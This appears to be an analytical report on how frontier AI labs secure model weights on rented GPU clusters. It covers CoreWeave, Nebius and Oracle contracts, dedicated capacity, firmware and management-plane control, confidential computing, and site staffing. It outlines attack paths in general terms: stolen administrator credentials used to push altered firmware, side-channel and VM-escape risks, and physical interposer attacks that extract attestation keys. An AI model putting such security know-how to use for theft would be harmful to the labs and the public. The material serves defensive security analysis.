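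Size doesn't explain the difference between Meta's and OpenAI's terms well. Meta is much richer, and in September 2025 it ordered $14.2 billion of capacity while OpenAI ordered $6.5 billion. Meta may have been a small customer when it signed the main text of its contract, because CoreWeave was still small at the end of 2023. But by September 2025 it could have asked for OpenAI's terms. Either it didn't ask, CoreWeave refused, or the improvements are in the order form.

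The type of service explains more. OpenAI's agreement is for bare metal, while Meta's covers infrastructure, software platforms and containers (packaged programs that the provider runs on its machines). A provider that runs the customer's operating system and scheduler has to look inside them to fix problems, and it needs usage records to bill for machines rented by the hour. It also has more reason to want an emergency switch if customers share its software. The agreement in Law Insider's excerpt fits this pattern if it also covers a managed service, but the excerpt doesn't show whether it does. However, Meta's agreement is broad enough to include bare metal, so the September 2025 order might be for bare metal too.

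Running the operating system doesn't give CoreWeave a reason to refuse a feasible security upgrade or leave the upgrade's price open, and it doesn't require such broad freedom to change the service. Bargaining power probably mattered most in these clauses. Only two months before the May 2025 agreement, CoreWeave had given OpenAI shares in return for signing their first contract.

The dates of the agreements may also have mattered. RAND's scale of attackers, which gave labs a common way to describe the security they wanted, didn't exist when Meta signed. But older contracts aren't always weaker. CoreWeave and Microsoft signed their master agreement in February 2023, so if the share-sale papers contain it, CoreWeave had accepted a broad duty to cover security claims months before it signed with Meta.

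Meta may have wanted different things from OpenAI. Its agreement refers to advertisers and data protection authorities, and forbids CoreWeave to use telephone numbers in Meta's files for advertising without Meta's permission. That restriction is odd in a contract for GPUs but natural in a standard form for companies that handle Meta users' personal data. At the time, Meta was publishing the weights of its Llama models, so the theft of a released model would have done it little harm. OpenAI sold access to models whose weights it kept secret, so it had more reason to use its bargaining power to keep CoreWeave out of its files, while Meta had more reason to seek control over what the public heard about a leak.

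Unpublished terms could overturn any of these explanations, but they matter more for the OpenAI agreement than for Meta's. The main text of Meta's agreement prevails over the exhibits, so the secret security exhibit can't take away CoreWeave's right to suspend the service, though an order form or an amendment could. In OpenAI's agreement, the exhibits prevail. Exhibit E could therefore give CoreWeave a right to inspect OpenAI's servers that the main text denies it, or impose restrictions on CoreWeave that aren't in the main text.

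## Can a customer demand a cluster to itself?

A large customer can get GPU servers that nobody else uses. OpenAI's agreement with CoreWeave provides for them, and Microsoft and Meta have each ordered more than $10 billion of dedicated capacity from Nebius, a neocloud based in Amsterdam. But as far as the published terms show, these customers reserved only computing capacity, not the network, the management plane, the building or the provider's staff.

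### What "exclusive use" covers

OpenAI's agreement with CoreWeave defines Reserved Instances as "the exclusive use of a specified amount and type of compute configuration", with the amount and type set in an order form. If the form specifies 10,000 servers of a certain model, CoreWeave has to keep 10,000 such servers free of other customers' work. The definition doesn't require CoreWeave to provide the same 10,000 servers throughout or to house them in a separate hall.

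This matters when a server fails, because the identical replacement could be new or could come from another customer's cluster. The published text has a rule for clearing servers that CoreWeave takes back from OpenAI after terminating the contract, but none for clearing servers that another customer used before OpenAI. A replacement could therefore arrive with a network card that an earlier customer had tampered with. OpenAI could require new replacements in an order form, or check each replacement's firmware before using it.

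The exclusive right is also limited to reserved machines. The agreement lets OpenAI rent extra machines on demand if an order form allows it, and those machines may have run another company's code earlier the same day. A lab that cares about exclusivity would keep unreleased weights off them.

The agreement defines "CoreWeave Systems" as all the equipment behind the service, including the servers, and the definition does not reserve the other equipment for OpenAI alone. Unless an order form already gives OpenAI a separate hall or network, OpenAI would have to request one as a paid new feature.

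### Microsoft's capacity at Vineland

Nebius' *Commercial Agreement with Microsoft* (2025), an SEC filing, describes a five-year deal for "dedicated GPU infrastructure capacity" at a new data center in Vineland, New Jersey. The deal is worth about $17.4 billion through 2031, and Microsoft can raise that to about $19.4 billion by buying more capacity. Nebius delivers the capacity in tranches, each with its own delivery date.

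Nebius's annual report of 30 April 2026 divides the deal into nine tranches, according to The Energy Mag's *Microsoft Committed $7 Billion Upfront in Nebius AI Deal*. Microsoft owes up to about $17.39 billion whether or not it uses the machines. About $6.96 billion of that, or 40%, is due upfront, and Nebius bills the rest monthly until October 2031. The upfront payments don't seem to be due on signing, because they depend on Nebius deploying the machines and making them available. At the end of 2025, Nebius held about $1.58 billion in deferred revenue, which is usually money received for services not yet delivered. Even if all of it came from Microsoft, Microsoft had not yet paid most of the upfront amount.

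Paying in stages could give Microsoft some power over security if it could withhold payment for a tranche that failed a security test. But the disclosed conditions cover only deployment and availability, so a tranche could meet them and still have a badly protected management plane.

Microsoft's disclosed remedies also mostly cover late delivery and downtime. If a tranche is late, Nebius owes damages that the contract fixes in advance. Microsoft may cancel the tranche after a grace period, but only if Nebius can't provide alternative capacity. If Nebius misses its uptime targets, Microsoft can get service credits or cancel a tranche.

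The rule on alternative capacity makes it less likely that Microsoft bought a particular, specially protected site. If Nebius missed a delivery date at Vineland, it could offer equivalent GPUs in another building, possibly one with a different landlord and other customers. The filing doesn't indicate whether Microsoft could refuse on security grounds. If it couldn't, Nebius could meet its delivery obligation with machines in a building Microsoft had never inspected.

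Nebius' filing summarizes the agreement but does not attach it. The summary mentions service levels, warranties, indemnities and limits on liability, but not security standards, inspections or whose software runs on the machines. The attached press release mentions software and hardware that Nebius designs in-house, but only in a general description of the company. Microsoft may have negotiated detailed security terms that Nebius did not need to disclose to investors.

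Either company can terminate the whole agreement if the other commits a material breach and doesn't fix it within 60 days. After a serious security failure, this would be the most obvious way for Microsoft to end the contract. Microsoft could move its data off the machines immediately, but it would still owe fees for the capacity it wasn't using unless some other term excused it. At the contract's average price, 60 days of the full capacity costs about $570 million.

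The filing also does not identify whose models will run at Vineland. Microsoft uses computing power itself and rents it to other companies. A frontier lab that got Vineland capacity through Microsoft would depend on Microsoft to pass the lab's security requirements to Nebius, and on Nebius to pass them to the company that runs the site.

### When the landlord turned off the generators

That company is DataOne, which is building the site for Nebius, according to SNJ Today's *Vineland Residents Protest $17B Microsoft-Linked AI Data Center Project*. In its 2025 filing, Nebius calls Vineland "its new data center" and does not mention DataOne.

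In November 2026, DataOne's decisions delayed Nebius's delivery of computing capacity to Microsoft. Jolyen (2026), in *Nebius Plans $45 Billion AI Infrastructure Spending Despite Microsoft Project Delays*, reports that DataOne stopped using temporary generators earlier than expected while it switched to fuel cells. Regulators had fined DataOne $1.1 million for running gas generators without permits. Nebius now expected to deliver just over half of Microsoft's capacity by the end of 2026 and the rest in the second quarter of 2027.

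Microsoft had paid for machines that no other customer could use, but a supplier two contracts away still determined when it could switch them on. This was a power problem, not a security failure, but if DataOne also controls the doors and guards, Microsoft depends on it for physical security in the same way. Nebius plans to rely more on sites it develops and operates itself, which would remove one company from the chain.

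The delay also made Microsoft's right to cancel look weaker. Nebius said Microsoft had taken part in the new planning, but did not confirm that Microsoft had accepted the new dates. Bagalkote's *Analyst Shrugs Off Nebius Data Center Delay As 'Slight Blemish'* cites an analyst at Rosenblatt Securities who believed Nebius might be able to charge higher prices if Microsoft cancelled. If he was right, the threat of cancellation gave Microsoft little power over Nebius even when Nebius was late. Cancellation would still have been risky for Nebius, which was counting on contracts like Microsoft's to support its borrowing. Its shares fell about 17% on the day it announced the delay, a lower revenue forecast and its spending plans.

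### Which risks a dedicated cluster removes

A dedicated cluster protects a lab mainly from other customers. On a shared server, another customer might use a program that breaks out of its virtual machine and reads the lab's memory. The customer might also infer secrets from small changes in speed as the two programs compete for the same hardware, which is called a side-channel attack. An ordinary customer with no program on the lab's servers can't carry out either attack.

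Nebius and Crusoe already rent each GPU server whole to one customer as a standard product, so a customer can avoid sharing a server without reserving a whole cluster. A long reservation also keeps the same servers with one customer, so fewer earlier users have had a chance to tamper with them. At Vineland, Nebius is buying equipment specifically for Microsoft's contract, so most of the servers are probably new, and no other customer should use them for five years.

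Everything outside the servers needs its own separation, and the public evidence for that is thin.

| What the customer reserves | Danger it reduces | Evidence in Nebius' filings and OpenAI's published agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Servers | Other customers' programs on the same machine, and tampering by earlier users | OpenAI's "exclusive use"; "dedicated" GPU capacity for Microsoft and Meta |
| Network and storage | A break-in that spreads from another customer's cluster | None |
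| Management plane | An attack through tools that also control other customers' machines | None |
| Hall or building | Other customers' staff, visitors and equipment | None |
| Provider's technicians and administrators | Staff who also work on a competitor's machines | None |

The management plane is probably the most serious gap. An attacker who stole the password of a neocloud administrator responsible for six customers' clusters could use the provider's own tools to load altered firmware onto all six, even if each customer had its servers to itself. A separate management plane for one customer would limit the damage if it also had separate passwords and administrators. If the same administrators used the same laptops to run both that plane and the shared one, an attacker could get into both through a laptop. Controlling its own operating system helps protect a lab against some of these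 attacks, but not reliably against one that starts in the firmware.

A training run saves its checkpoints to storage that is often on separate machines, so a thief who reaches the storage may not need to touch a GPU server. If several customers share a storage system, a mistake in its access settings could expose one customer's files to another. Encryption with keys that only the lab holds is a good defence here too.

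Physical access remains a risk too. Reserving servers doesn't keep out people who can walk up to the racks, who may work for the neocloud, the landlord or a hardware supplier. A large order can have some of the same effect as reserving a building. Bagalkote describes the 300-megawatt Vineland site as "largely booked" by Microsoft, which leaves fewer outsiders with a reason to be there. But Nebius could presumably rent the rest to someone else unless the contract forbids it.

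Finally, a dedicated cluster can make a lab's machines easier to find. In a large shared cloud, an attacker first has to work out which of thousands of servers hold the weights. But anyone can read in a securities filing that Microsoft has dedicated machines at Vineland, and local newspapers have covered the site in detail. A well-resourced attacker could probably find the address of a big cluster anyway, so this is a reason to protect a dedicated site better rather than avoid one.

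### What Meta and Anthropic have disclosed since

Meta has bought both dedicated and leftover capacity from Nebius under one agreement. Nebius' filing, *Commercial Agreement with Meta* (2026), values the deal, signed on 13 March, at up to $27 billion. That includes $12 billion for "dedicated GPU capacity clusters" in several locations, with deliveries from early 2027. The orders also include storage and connectivity, but the filing doesn't describe those as dedicated.

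The other $15 billion covers capacity in certain other clusters, which Nebius plans to offer first to customers of its ordinary cloud. Meta must buy whatever remains unsold, until five years after Nebius first deployed it. Meta could therefore share clusters with other companies. If Nebius can require Meta to take capacity partway through the five years, some of Meta's machines might also have had earlier users.

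So more than half of the maximum value is for capacity that the filing doesn't describe as dedicated. Meta could still protect its most valuable models by keeping them on the dedicated part and using the rest for less sensitive work. But it evidently didn't make exclusivity a condition of doing business with Nebius. According to the press release, Meta made the second commitment "in connection with access to" Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips, which suggests it accepted the leftover capacity partly to get the chips.

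Spreading the dedicated clusters over several locations also complicates their security, because each location may have its own landlord, guards and repair crew. If Meta wanted the same rules everywhere, Nebius would have to get every landlord to accept them.

Less is public about whether Anthropic's rented machines are dedicated, and the known terms of its contracts with Nscale and Lambda don't settle the question. Anthropic is also moving towards dedicated data centers that it leases directly, which could give it sole use of the building as well as the servers. Under its deal with SpaceX, by contrast, a competitor's parent company runs the Colossus II site, even if no one else uses Anthropic's servers there.

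### Why exclusivity is weak evidence of power over security

Customers have good reasons besides preventing theft to want a dedicated cluster. A large training run splits its work across thousands of GPUs, which regularly have to wait for one another, so a slow connection to a few servers can slow the whole run. Reserving neighbouring machines can avoid much of the delay that other customers' traffic causes. It also guarantees supply. Windows Central's *Microsoft’s $17.4B bet on Nebius isn’t just about scale* presents the deal as a matter of control, but the reasons it gives are faster access to capacity, a wider choice of suppliers and freeing Microsoft to use its money and staff elsewhere.

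A neocloud also benefits from selling dedicated capacity, so the customer may not have to bargain hard for it. Nebius told investors that Microsoft's credit would let it borrow against the Microsoft contract on better terms. Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rises After $3 Billion Meta AI Infrastructure Deal* reports that in November 2025 Nebius also sold Meta about $3 billion of capacity over five years, and that its chief executive, Arkady Volozh, wrote that available capacity was the only limit on the contract's size. Even CoreWeave's 2022 online terms provided for customers with reserved machines, so a customer doesn't need Microsoft's bargaining power to get them.

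Microsoft does seem to want more influence over its suppliers. Jolyen, citing Bloomberg, reports that Microsoft is increasing its oversight of Nebius, IREN and Nscale. But this follows delays in construction and power, which again suggests that supply is its main concern.

As the objection shows, outsiders can learn little about a customer's power over security from its dedicated capacity, but such customers may still have that power. A server that Microsoft reserved for speed also keeps out other customers' programs just as well as one reserved for security. Dedicated capacity makes later security demands easier to meet, too. If one customer fills a hall, the neocloud can change how it updates firmware there without needing other customers to agree.

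A separation that costs money without improving performance or supply would be better evidence. A separate management plane doesn't make training faster, and a repair crew barred from working for competitors probably makes repairs slower. If an order form included either one, the customer must have wanted it for security or confidentiality. A term that made payment depend on passing a security test would be similarly informative, as would a right to refuse alternative capacity in a less secure building.

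A customer's behaviour during a shortage could also answer the objection. If Nebius offered Microsoft other machines while the second half of Vineland was late, and Microsoft waited because the building that housed them was less secure, that would show Microsoft valued security above supply. Neither company has reported such an offer or refusal.

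## Can a lab run its own security stack on rented hardware?

A lab that rents bare metal can run most of its own security stack, but normally not the firmware or the management plane, because the neocloud needs both to repair the machines. Confidential computing, which encrypts data even while a chip is working on it, partly makes up for this by letting the lab refuse to send its weights to a server that fails an automatic check. Several neoclouds were introducing the technology in 2026, though there is no public evidence that a frontier lab uses it on neocloud machines. Confidential computing gives much weaker protection against someone who can open the server.

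### Control layer by layer

No order form for a frontier lab's cluster is public, so the table is inferred from how the hardware works and from OpenAI's agreement with CoreWeave.

| Layer | Can a bare metal customer control it? | What the neocloud has to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware and remote-management controller | Rarely | The ability to update, restart and diagnose servers |
| Boot verification | Partly, if the neocloud installs the lab's keys | The ability to start test software on faulty servers |
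| Operating system | Yes | Nothing, while the lab is using the server |
| Scheduler | Yes | A way to learn which servers are free for repair |
| Network cards that separate customers | Rarely | The power to assign each server to a customer |
| Storage encryption and keys | Yes, if the lab encrypts files before storing them | Drive replacement and a count of the space used |
| Identity | Yes, for its own systems | Accounts for its own administrators |
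| Logging | Yes, for its own systems | Records of uptime, faults and its own security events |

If a server freezes, a CoreWeave engineer can restart it or reinstall its firmware through its remote-management controller, a separate processor, and an intruder with the engineer's password can do the same.

Security software that runs in the operating system may not detect altered firmware. *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, 2026) reports that Nvidia and the security company Eclypsium demonstrated how an attack on AI infrastructure could affect a model's reasoning without being detected by ordinary security tools. Eclypsium sells firmware protection, so it has an interest in the result. But any program that inspects a server does depend on the layers beneath it for information about the machine.

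OpenAI can't simply install its own firmware. Section 3(c) of the agreement that CoreWeave filed forbids OpenAI to modify or reverse engineer any part of the CoreWeave Systems, which include the servers. It allows an exception for development work that both companies agree on, and a redaction beside the exception could widen it. OpenAI therefore depends on CoreWeave's firmware engineers. CoreWeave has advertised for one with experience of management controllers and boot verification, in a Built In listing titled *Staff Security Engineer, Firmware Security*. In a post about its architecture, CoreWeave says verification is "becoming integral" to how it brings new systems online, which suggests the work is not finished.

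Boot verification comes in two forms. In verified boot, each piece of software checks the digital signature on the next piece before starting it, so a server that holds the lab's keys won't start an operating system the lab hasn't signed. However, whoever controls the firmware can usually replace those keys or turn the check off. Measured boot doesn't block any software, but the server records a fingerprint of each piece as it loads. Another computer can then compare the fingerprints with an approved list, which lets the lab detect unapproved software after it has started.

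The lab has much more freedom above the firmware. In CoreWeave's managed service, automated systems undo any changes customers make to the components CoreWeave manages. They also detect a failing GPU, stop giving it new work and arrange a replacement. A bare metal customer runs the scheduler itself, so it has to move its work off a faulty server and tell CoreWeave that the server is free. OpenAI's agreement provides for a ticketing process with agreed response times for server and network repairs. This probably makes repairs slower, but CoreWeave's technicians don't need a login to OpenAI's systems.

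Control of the network card is harder to hand over to a lab. CoreWeave uses a type with its own processors and operating system, which it calls a "computer-in-front-of-a-computer". According to *Nimbus*, CoreWeave's page about the software on these cards, the cards keep customers' networks apart and leave the rack switches only to forward traffic. CoreWeave's control software also manages firmware upgrades and confirms that each server has joined the right customer's cluster. In the managed service, the card also handles booting the server over the network.

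If a lab controlled this card, a mistake or a break-in on its side could open a path into another customer's network. CoreWeave has good reason to refuse that control in a shared building, but less reason in a hall where one customer has a separate network. Newer hardware doesn't seem to give customers more control. For its Vera Rubin racks, Nvidia has introduced BlueField Astra, which it presents as a new way for service providers to manage and secure rented machines. A lab that distrusts the card can encrypt its traffic before it reaches the card, though encrypting the very fast traffic between GPUs could slow a training run.

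A lab that manages its own storage keys may still expose them to the provider. CoreWeave says customers can manage their own keys for its object storage, which holds large files such as checkpoints. But this is server-side encryption, meaning CoreWeave's servers encrypt the files and handle the key while doing so. If the lab encrypts a checkpoint on its own rented server before storing it, CoreWeave holds only unreadable data, and can still replace drives and bill for the space.

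The lab can use its own login system, but it can't cancel a CoreWeave administrator's account. The design that OpenAI published in 2024 for its research clusters on Microsoft's Azure cloud involved a similar dependence. It used Microsoft's Entra ID service to check logins and key management services to store passwords and other secrets, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure*. On bare metal, OpenAI could replace Entra ID with a service that the neocloud doesn't run.

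Each company's logs also miss part of what happens, so an investigator would need both sets. OpenAI's logs would show a login to its operating system, but not an engineer using the management controller to restart the server. CoreWeave's would show the restart, but not which files a program opened afterwards.

CoreWeave can bill customers without seeing inside the servers. Customers typically rent whole clusters for a fixed term and get guaranteed access to perhaps 95% of the GPUs each month, according to Lockwood's notes on the company. To show it met such a guarantee, CoreWeave has to know how many GPUs were working, but not what they were running.

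### Specifications from OpenAI

A clause about security tests suggests that OpenAI helped to design parts of CoreWeave's own systems. If OpenAI tests those systems for weaknesses, the results are normally CoreWeave's confidential information. But results for parts that "are based on or implement specifications provided by OpenAI" are confidential to both companies.

The wording looks specific to this deal, because it names OpenAI where the agreement nearly always says "Customer". Section 5(a) also names OpenAI, saying that CoreWeave owns the CoreWeave Systems but not any intellectual property in them that belongs to OpenAI. The lawyers evidently expected CoreWeave's systems to contain some of OpenAI's designs or software, which fits with the agreement's references to joint development work.

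In a job advertisement for a *Hardware Platform Security Architect*, OpenAI asks for someone to work with outside partners on meeting its "trusted computing and cryptographic requirements". The advertisement doesn't mention CoreWeave, and the partners could be chip makers rather than neoclouds.

None of this proves that OpenAI controls the firmware. Its specifications might cover network layout or rack cooling and have little to do with security. The parties might also have included the clause before OpenAI had supplied any specifications. Even if OpenAI did write the specification for a management controller, it wouldn't necessarily have the password. OpenAI would have firmer control if an order form listed the design as a Technical Specification, because CoreWeave needs consent to change those.

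Shared confidentiality could limit what other customers learn about flaws in the systems they use. Suppose OpenAI found a flaw in a part that CoreWeave had built to OpenAI's design and also used elsewhere. CoreWeave could repair the part everywhere, but it might need OpenAI's permission to tell other customers what was wrong.

### Relying on CoreWeave's own security

A lab can also leave most of the security work to CoreWeave. According to CoreWeave's July 2026 documentation, clusters in its managed service include endpoint protection from the security company CrowdStrike by default. This software runs on each server and looks for suspicious behaviour, such as a program trying to collect passwords. Customers can add their own monitoring tools and let staff log in through an outside identity service such as Okta. CoreWeave's object storage also keeps an audit log.

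CrowdStrike and CoreWeave announced their partnership in November 2025. CrowdStrike (2025) said that it would combine its Falcon security platform with CoreWeave's cloud to give customers "infrastructure that is secure by design". The announcement contains no test results and no details about which servers the software runs on or who receives its data.

Endpoint software needs deep access to the operating system, so a lab that accepts it has to trust CrowdStrike and anyone who can change the software's settings or send it an update. The agreement's ban on opening OpenAI's files and its limits on telemetry would probably prevent CoreWeave from installing the software on OpenAI's bare metal machines without OpenAI's approval. CoreWeave could still use it on its own management servers, where it might catch an intruder before they reached the firmware of OpenAI's machines.

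A small company may well be safer with CoreWeave's security stack than with its own. A start-up with three engineers could easily leave a server unpatched for months, while CoreWeave employs specialists and can learn from attacks on many clusters. Its products are more useful against outsiders and other customers than against a dishonest CoreWeave administrator, or an intruder with that administrator's password, because CoreWeave runs both the systems and most of the controls meant to protect them. CoreWeave also says that it accesses stored customer data "only as needed for critical operations", which is a looser limit than the one in OpenAI's agreement.

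### How a server gets the key

Ordinary encryption protects weights on a drive or a network cable, but a processor has to decrypt them to use them. *Security Model*, by the AI developer Cohere, explains that during that time, a company that supplies the computers and the virtualisation layer could read anything in the server's memory. Methods of computing directly on encrypted data aren't yet practical for AI inference at scale, according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025).

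Confidential computing closes part of this gap with a trusted execution environment, an area protected by the hardware. Even the operating system underneath can't read the memory inside it, and the hardware disables debugging tools that could reveal its contents. The hardware can also produce an attestation, a signed report of which software is running.

The protected area can be a whole virtual machine. Developers can move ordinary programs into it without rewriting them for a special chip, according to *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* by MIRI, a research group that works on risks from advanced AI.

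Suppose a lab wants to run an unreleased model on an eight-GPU server in a neocloud's building. It could proceed as follows:

1. The lab encrypts the weights on its own premises and copies the encrypted file to the neocloud's storage. The key stays on a key server that the lab runs somewhere else.
2. The rented server starts a confidential virtual machine. The processor encrypts the machine's memory and records fingerprints of the software it loads.
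3. The lab's key server sends a random number. The processor and the GPUs include it in their signed reports, so that an attacker can't send an old report instead.
4. A verification service checks the signatures and compares the fingerprints with an approved list.
5. If everything matches, the key server sends the key over an encrypted connection that ends inside the virtual machine.
6. The virtual machine decrypts the weights, then encrypts them again for the trip to the GPUs, which decrypt them in their own protected memory.

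Nvidia runs a verification service of this kind and describes how model keys are released after a successful check. A lab could also run its own service or use an independent one. Cohere, for example, uses one from Intel, according to Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer*.

A technician who steals the drive now gets an encrypted file. An administrator who reads the server's memory from outside the virtual machine sees encrypted data. If someone changes software that the fingerprints cover, the server fails the check at its next start and doesn't receive the key.

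The same mechanism would give the lab a practical veto over some of the neocloud's updates. If CoreWeave installed new firmware that changed the fingerprints, the lab's key server would lock out every restarted machine until the lab approved the new version. The lab could enforce this veto without suing, but the locked-out machines would sit idle. If this happened across OpenAI's September 2025 order, each idle day would waste about $3 million at the order's average price, so the companies would need to agree beforehand on who pays for the idle time.

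Nvidia says the check usually happens once, at startup, so it wouldn't catch an attacker who later broke into the approved software through an unknown flaw. It confirms only that the server is running the code the lab chose, so a server would pass even if that code contained a mistake that leaks weights. The lab also has to trust the companies that make the chips. Anyone who stole the secret keys behind the signatures could forge a report.

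### Designs from OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI asked for this kind of protection in May 2024, as the first of six measures in its post on secure infrastructure. It wanted GPUs with cryptographically verifiable identities and weights that stayed encrypted until loading, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for advanced AI*. OpenAI was proposing this to the industry, not describing its own clusters.

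Anthropic published a more detailed design in June 2025 with Pattern Labs, a security company now called Irregular. It covers GPUs with and without their own protected area. If a GPU has one, the weights can travel to it encrypted. Otherwise, engineers have to attach the GPU to the main processor's protected area.

For models that need security level 4 or 5 on RAND's scale, Pattern Labs and Anthropic go further and suggest that the lab might seal off the weights, even from its own staff, as soon as training starts. They also repeat three conditions from RAND's report: the hardware must resist physical attacks, the encryption key must be created and kept inside the protected area, and the lab must audit and sign the code in advance. A lab can audit and sign the code by itself, but it needs suitable hardware to meet the other two conditions.

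The design covers only inference, so it doesn't explain how to protect a training run. It also treats the GPU as a single device and leaves out the links between GPUs. This is a serious omission because the largest models don't fit on one GPU and constantly send data between many. In *Trusted Hardware for AI Workloads*, Egan asked security researchers to work on unsolved problems including secure links, fast attestation and key management for whole clusters.

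Pattern Labs and Anthropic give Amazon's Nitro system as an example of restricting what a cloud company's own staff can do. Amazon designed Nitro to shut out its operators entirely, promised this in its service terms and had an outside company check it. A lab could ask a neocloud for all three. CoreWeave's agreement with OpenAI bans CoreWeave from reading OpenAI's files, but the published text doesn't require hardware that enforces the ban.

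### What neoclouds offered in 2026

The hardware was not ready for large models when OpenAI signed that agreement. Three months later, in August 2025, Nvidia (2025) listed confidential computing on its B200 for only one GPU at a time. The older Hopper generation had an eight-GPU mode, but Nvidia listed virtualisation software as a requirement, which a bare metal customer would have had to add itself.

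By March 2026, Corvex, a small GPU cloud, claimed to have confidential computing in production on servers with B200 GPUs. BriefGlance's *Corvex Achieves Confidential Computing Milestone on NVIDIA HGX B200 Systems* (2026) reports the company's claims that the system encrypted traffic between GPUs and ran at close to normal speed. The article names no frontier lab as a customer.

The larger neoclouds CoreWeave, Nebius, Lambda, Nscale and SpaceXAI were all "adopting" Nvidia's confidential computing, according to GamesBeat's *Nvidia Vera Rubin ramps into full production for fall launch — again*. "Adopting" could mean anything from a test to a finished product. CoreWeave already advertised confidential computing on the RTX PRO 6000, but that GPU serves a broad market, including graphics rendering, and is not the usual choice for training a frontier model.

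Vera Rubin is more relevant to frontier labs. Nvidia claims it is the first platform to put a whole rack inside one trusted execution environment, which would protect the links between GPUs within the rack. A model that spans several racks would still need protection for the links between them. Nvidia says Vera Rubin racks are running at CoreWeave and Nebius, but that doesn't show that any customer there has turned on confidential computing.

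On 21 October 2026, Nvidia launched Confidential Bare Metal for developers of frontier models. According to Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026), a Chinese news report, it is meant to let them run sensitive work on dedicated servers at neoclouds and other outside companies, using hardware isolation and attestation. This is the closest match to what labs rent. If it works as intended, a lab could keep its own operating system and still check the server before releasing a key. But the launch doesn't show that anyone is using it, and contracts signed earlier may not oblige a neocloud to offer it. OpenAI could request it from CoreWeave as a paid new feature.

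The technology can also hide users' conversations from the companies that run the servers, which gives the labs another reason to adopt it. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, a forum post, gives a probability of about 70% that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch services of this kind by mid-2027. Customers who pay for privacy would then help pay to protect the weights. But a lab could build such a service at a hyperscaler or in its own data center, so the forecast doesn't imply that neoclouds will host it.

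### When someone can open the server

Confidential computing is much weaker against a person with tools and time at the rack. In 2025, university researchers showed that an attacker could get around the memory encryption of Intel and AMD processors by fitting a small device between the processor and its memory. In some of the attacks, they extracted the secret keys that sign attestation reports. With those keys, an attacker could make a computer he controls look like a genuine protected server, and the lab's key server might send it the key that decrypts the model weights.

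Intel and AMD replied that these products aren't designed to withstand physical attacks of this kind. That limit is reasonable for a bank that mainly fears hackers on the internet, but it leaves a large gap in a frontier lab's protection, because the neocloud's technicians and the landlord's staff work next to the machines every day. A lab therefore can't assume confidential computing satisfies RAND's first condition for the highest security levels.

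Confidential computing still makes theft harder. A dishonest administrator who might otherwise copy the weights from memory at his desk would probably need to install special equipment in a working server without setting off an alarm or appearing on camera. This makes locked racks and sensors that detect an open case more valuable, but the neocloud or its landlord normally has to install them.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes designing the building and the computers together, at purpose-built sites that could protect models against the most capable states. The design divides the system into strictly separated parts and uses links that can physically carry data in only one direction. A lab could hardly impose this design on a hall in an existing leased building, though it might negotiate some of it for a site still under construction.

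A lab can also keep its most dangerous models out of buildings it doesn't trust. OpenAI allows for this in its paper on partnerships with foreign governments, which says that some advanced models may carry risks incompatible with certain places of deployment. A lab can withhold models without the neocloud's cooperation, but it still has to find other work for the rented machines or pay for them to sit idle.

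## Who staffs and guards the site, and can a lab send its own people?

The company that rents out the machines, or its landlord, normally employs the technicians and guards at a rented data center. A lab can sometimes add its own people. OpenAI has advertised for technicians to work full-time at the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas. They would work beside Oracle's staff but have no authority over them. The main text of OpenAI's agreement with CoreWeave gives OpenAI no right to station anyone at a site. Staffing matters to a lab because encryption gives weights little protection from someone who can open the server.

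### The companies at Abilene

Crusoe develops the buildings at Abilene, the first site of OpenAI's Stargate plan. Oracle leases them, fills them with its own servers and supplies the computing power to OpenAI. This isn't an ordinary neocloud rental, though Crusoe does rent out GPUs elsewhere.

Data Center Map's *Crusoe Abilene Stargate Campus* also lists the site as the Lancium Clean Campus, after Crusoe's partner Lancium, which owns the land. Crusoe launched the project in June 2024. That October, according to the trade publication DCD, it joined the investment firms Blue Owl Capital and Primary Digital in a $3.4 billion venture to fund the campus. Oracle first agreed to lease part of the site and later planned to use all of it.

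Construction Owners reports that Oracle originally planned to sublet the site to Microsoft, which was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider at the time, for OpenAI's use. Under that plan, OpenAI would have had to send any request about the guards through Microsoft as well as Oracle. By early 2025, Microsoft had lost its exclusive position and the site had become part of Stargate.

The campus has eight buildings and a planned capacity of 1.2 gigawatts. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the computing equipment accounts for 824 megawatts. On 10 September 2026 Oracle told analysts that it had delivered six of the buildings to its customer, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that the last two were running by 1 November.

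Microsoft has since returned as a neighbor. In March 2026 OpenAI said it had dropped plans to expand the campus and would put the capacity elsewhere. Later that month Crusoe announced two buildings and a 900-megawatt power plant for Microsoft next to the campus, according to WTOP News' *Microsoft takes over a Texas AI data center expansion* (2026). Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion* projects that the buildings will open in September and November 2027. Microsoft owns roughly 27% of OpenAI but increasingly develops AI separately from it.

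| Company | Role at Abilene | Staff it has advertised for or expects |
|---|---|---|
| Lancium | Land | Unknown |
| Crusoe and its investors | Development and part-ownership of the buildings | Technicians, turbine operators and maintenance workers, though perhaps not all on Crusoe's payroll |
| Oracle | Tenant, owner of the chips and cloud operator | Technicians, site leads, a physical security manager |
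| OpenAI | User of the computing power | A few network and hardware technicians |
| Microsoft | Separate buildings next door, still under construction | Unknown |

### Who works in the buildings

DCD counted at least 35 openings for Oracle technicians at Abilene in 2025, plus several for night technicians. Oracle was also hiring a senior manager of operations, three site leads and a physical security manager. Crusoe expected more than 100 full-time jobs at the site, including data center technicians, turbine operators and maintenance workers, according to Advisor Perspectives (2025).

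It is unclear how Oracle and Crusoe divide responsibility for the site. According to DCD, Oracle appeared to run the data center, while Epoch AI treats Oracle as the owner of the chips but not the operator of the facility. Both could be right if Crusoe handles the power and cooling and Oracle handles the servers. That would be a normal split between landlord and tenant, but both companies expected to have data center technicians on site, so their staff may work in the same rooms.

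It's also unclear which company employs the guards. Oracle has advertised for a physical security manager, which suggests that it at least oversees security in the buildings it leases. The manager might supervise Oracle's own guards, hire a security company or check the work of guards whom Crusoe provides. Crusoe or Lancium might separately control the outer gates.

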